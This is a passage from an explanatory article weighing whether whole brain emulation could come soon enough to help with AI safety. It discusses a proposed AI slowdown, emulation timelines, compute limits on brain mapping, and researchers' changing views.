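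Safety work might not require a copy of a particular person. If the goal is only an AI that shares ordinary human values, a model of people in general could be better than a model of one person. But as Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate with the diary, a model can match the recordings without working the way a person does.

### Whether a slowdown would buy enough time

Slowing AI down would also give emulation more time. This became more realistic in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

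A delay of one or two years would help other kinds of safety research but would barely change the comparison with emulation. It would move OpenAI's target to 2029 or 2030, still before the lo-fi date of 2031 and well before the hi-fi date of 2034. For a hi-fi project starting in 2027 to finish first, the delay would have to last at least nine years, which is closer to a moratorium than to the slowdown Amodei proposed.

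A long pause in AI development could also slow emulation, depending on what it covered. Brain mapping relies on machine learning, so a strict limit on computing power could hold back the software that traces neurons. Governments could exempt brain research, but they would then have to decide whether a large network trained on human neural activity counted as neuroscience or AI.

Emulation might still be worth having if it came late. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that emulations could take part in a long period of reflection about humanity's future, or provide a reliable standard for what human values are. Both uses assume that people have survived the arrival of AGI with enough control to choose what happens next, so neither addresses the danger the workshops set out to reduce.

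Michael Florea calls neuroengineering "Plan A" for surviving AGI, but Schons writes that the speed of AI development has made him less certain that emulation could limit the harm from advanced AI. That hope was the main reason he began studying emulation. He now puts more weight on its value for medicine and for understanding the mind.

The project's short summary similarly recommends brain models for studying disease and cognition and for discovering how evolution solved hard computational problems, but it does not mention making AI safer. AI developers could also use those solutions, which is what critics of emulation research fear most.
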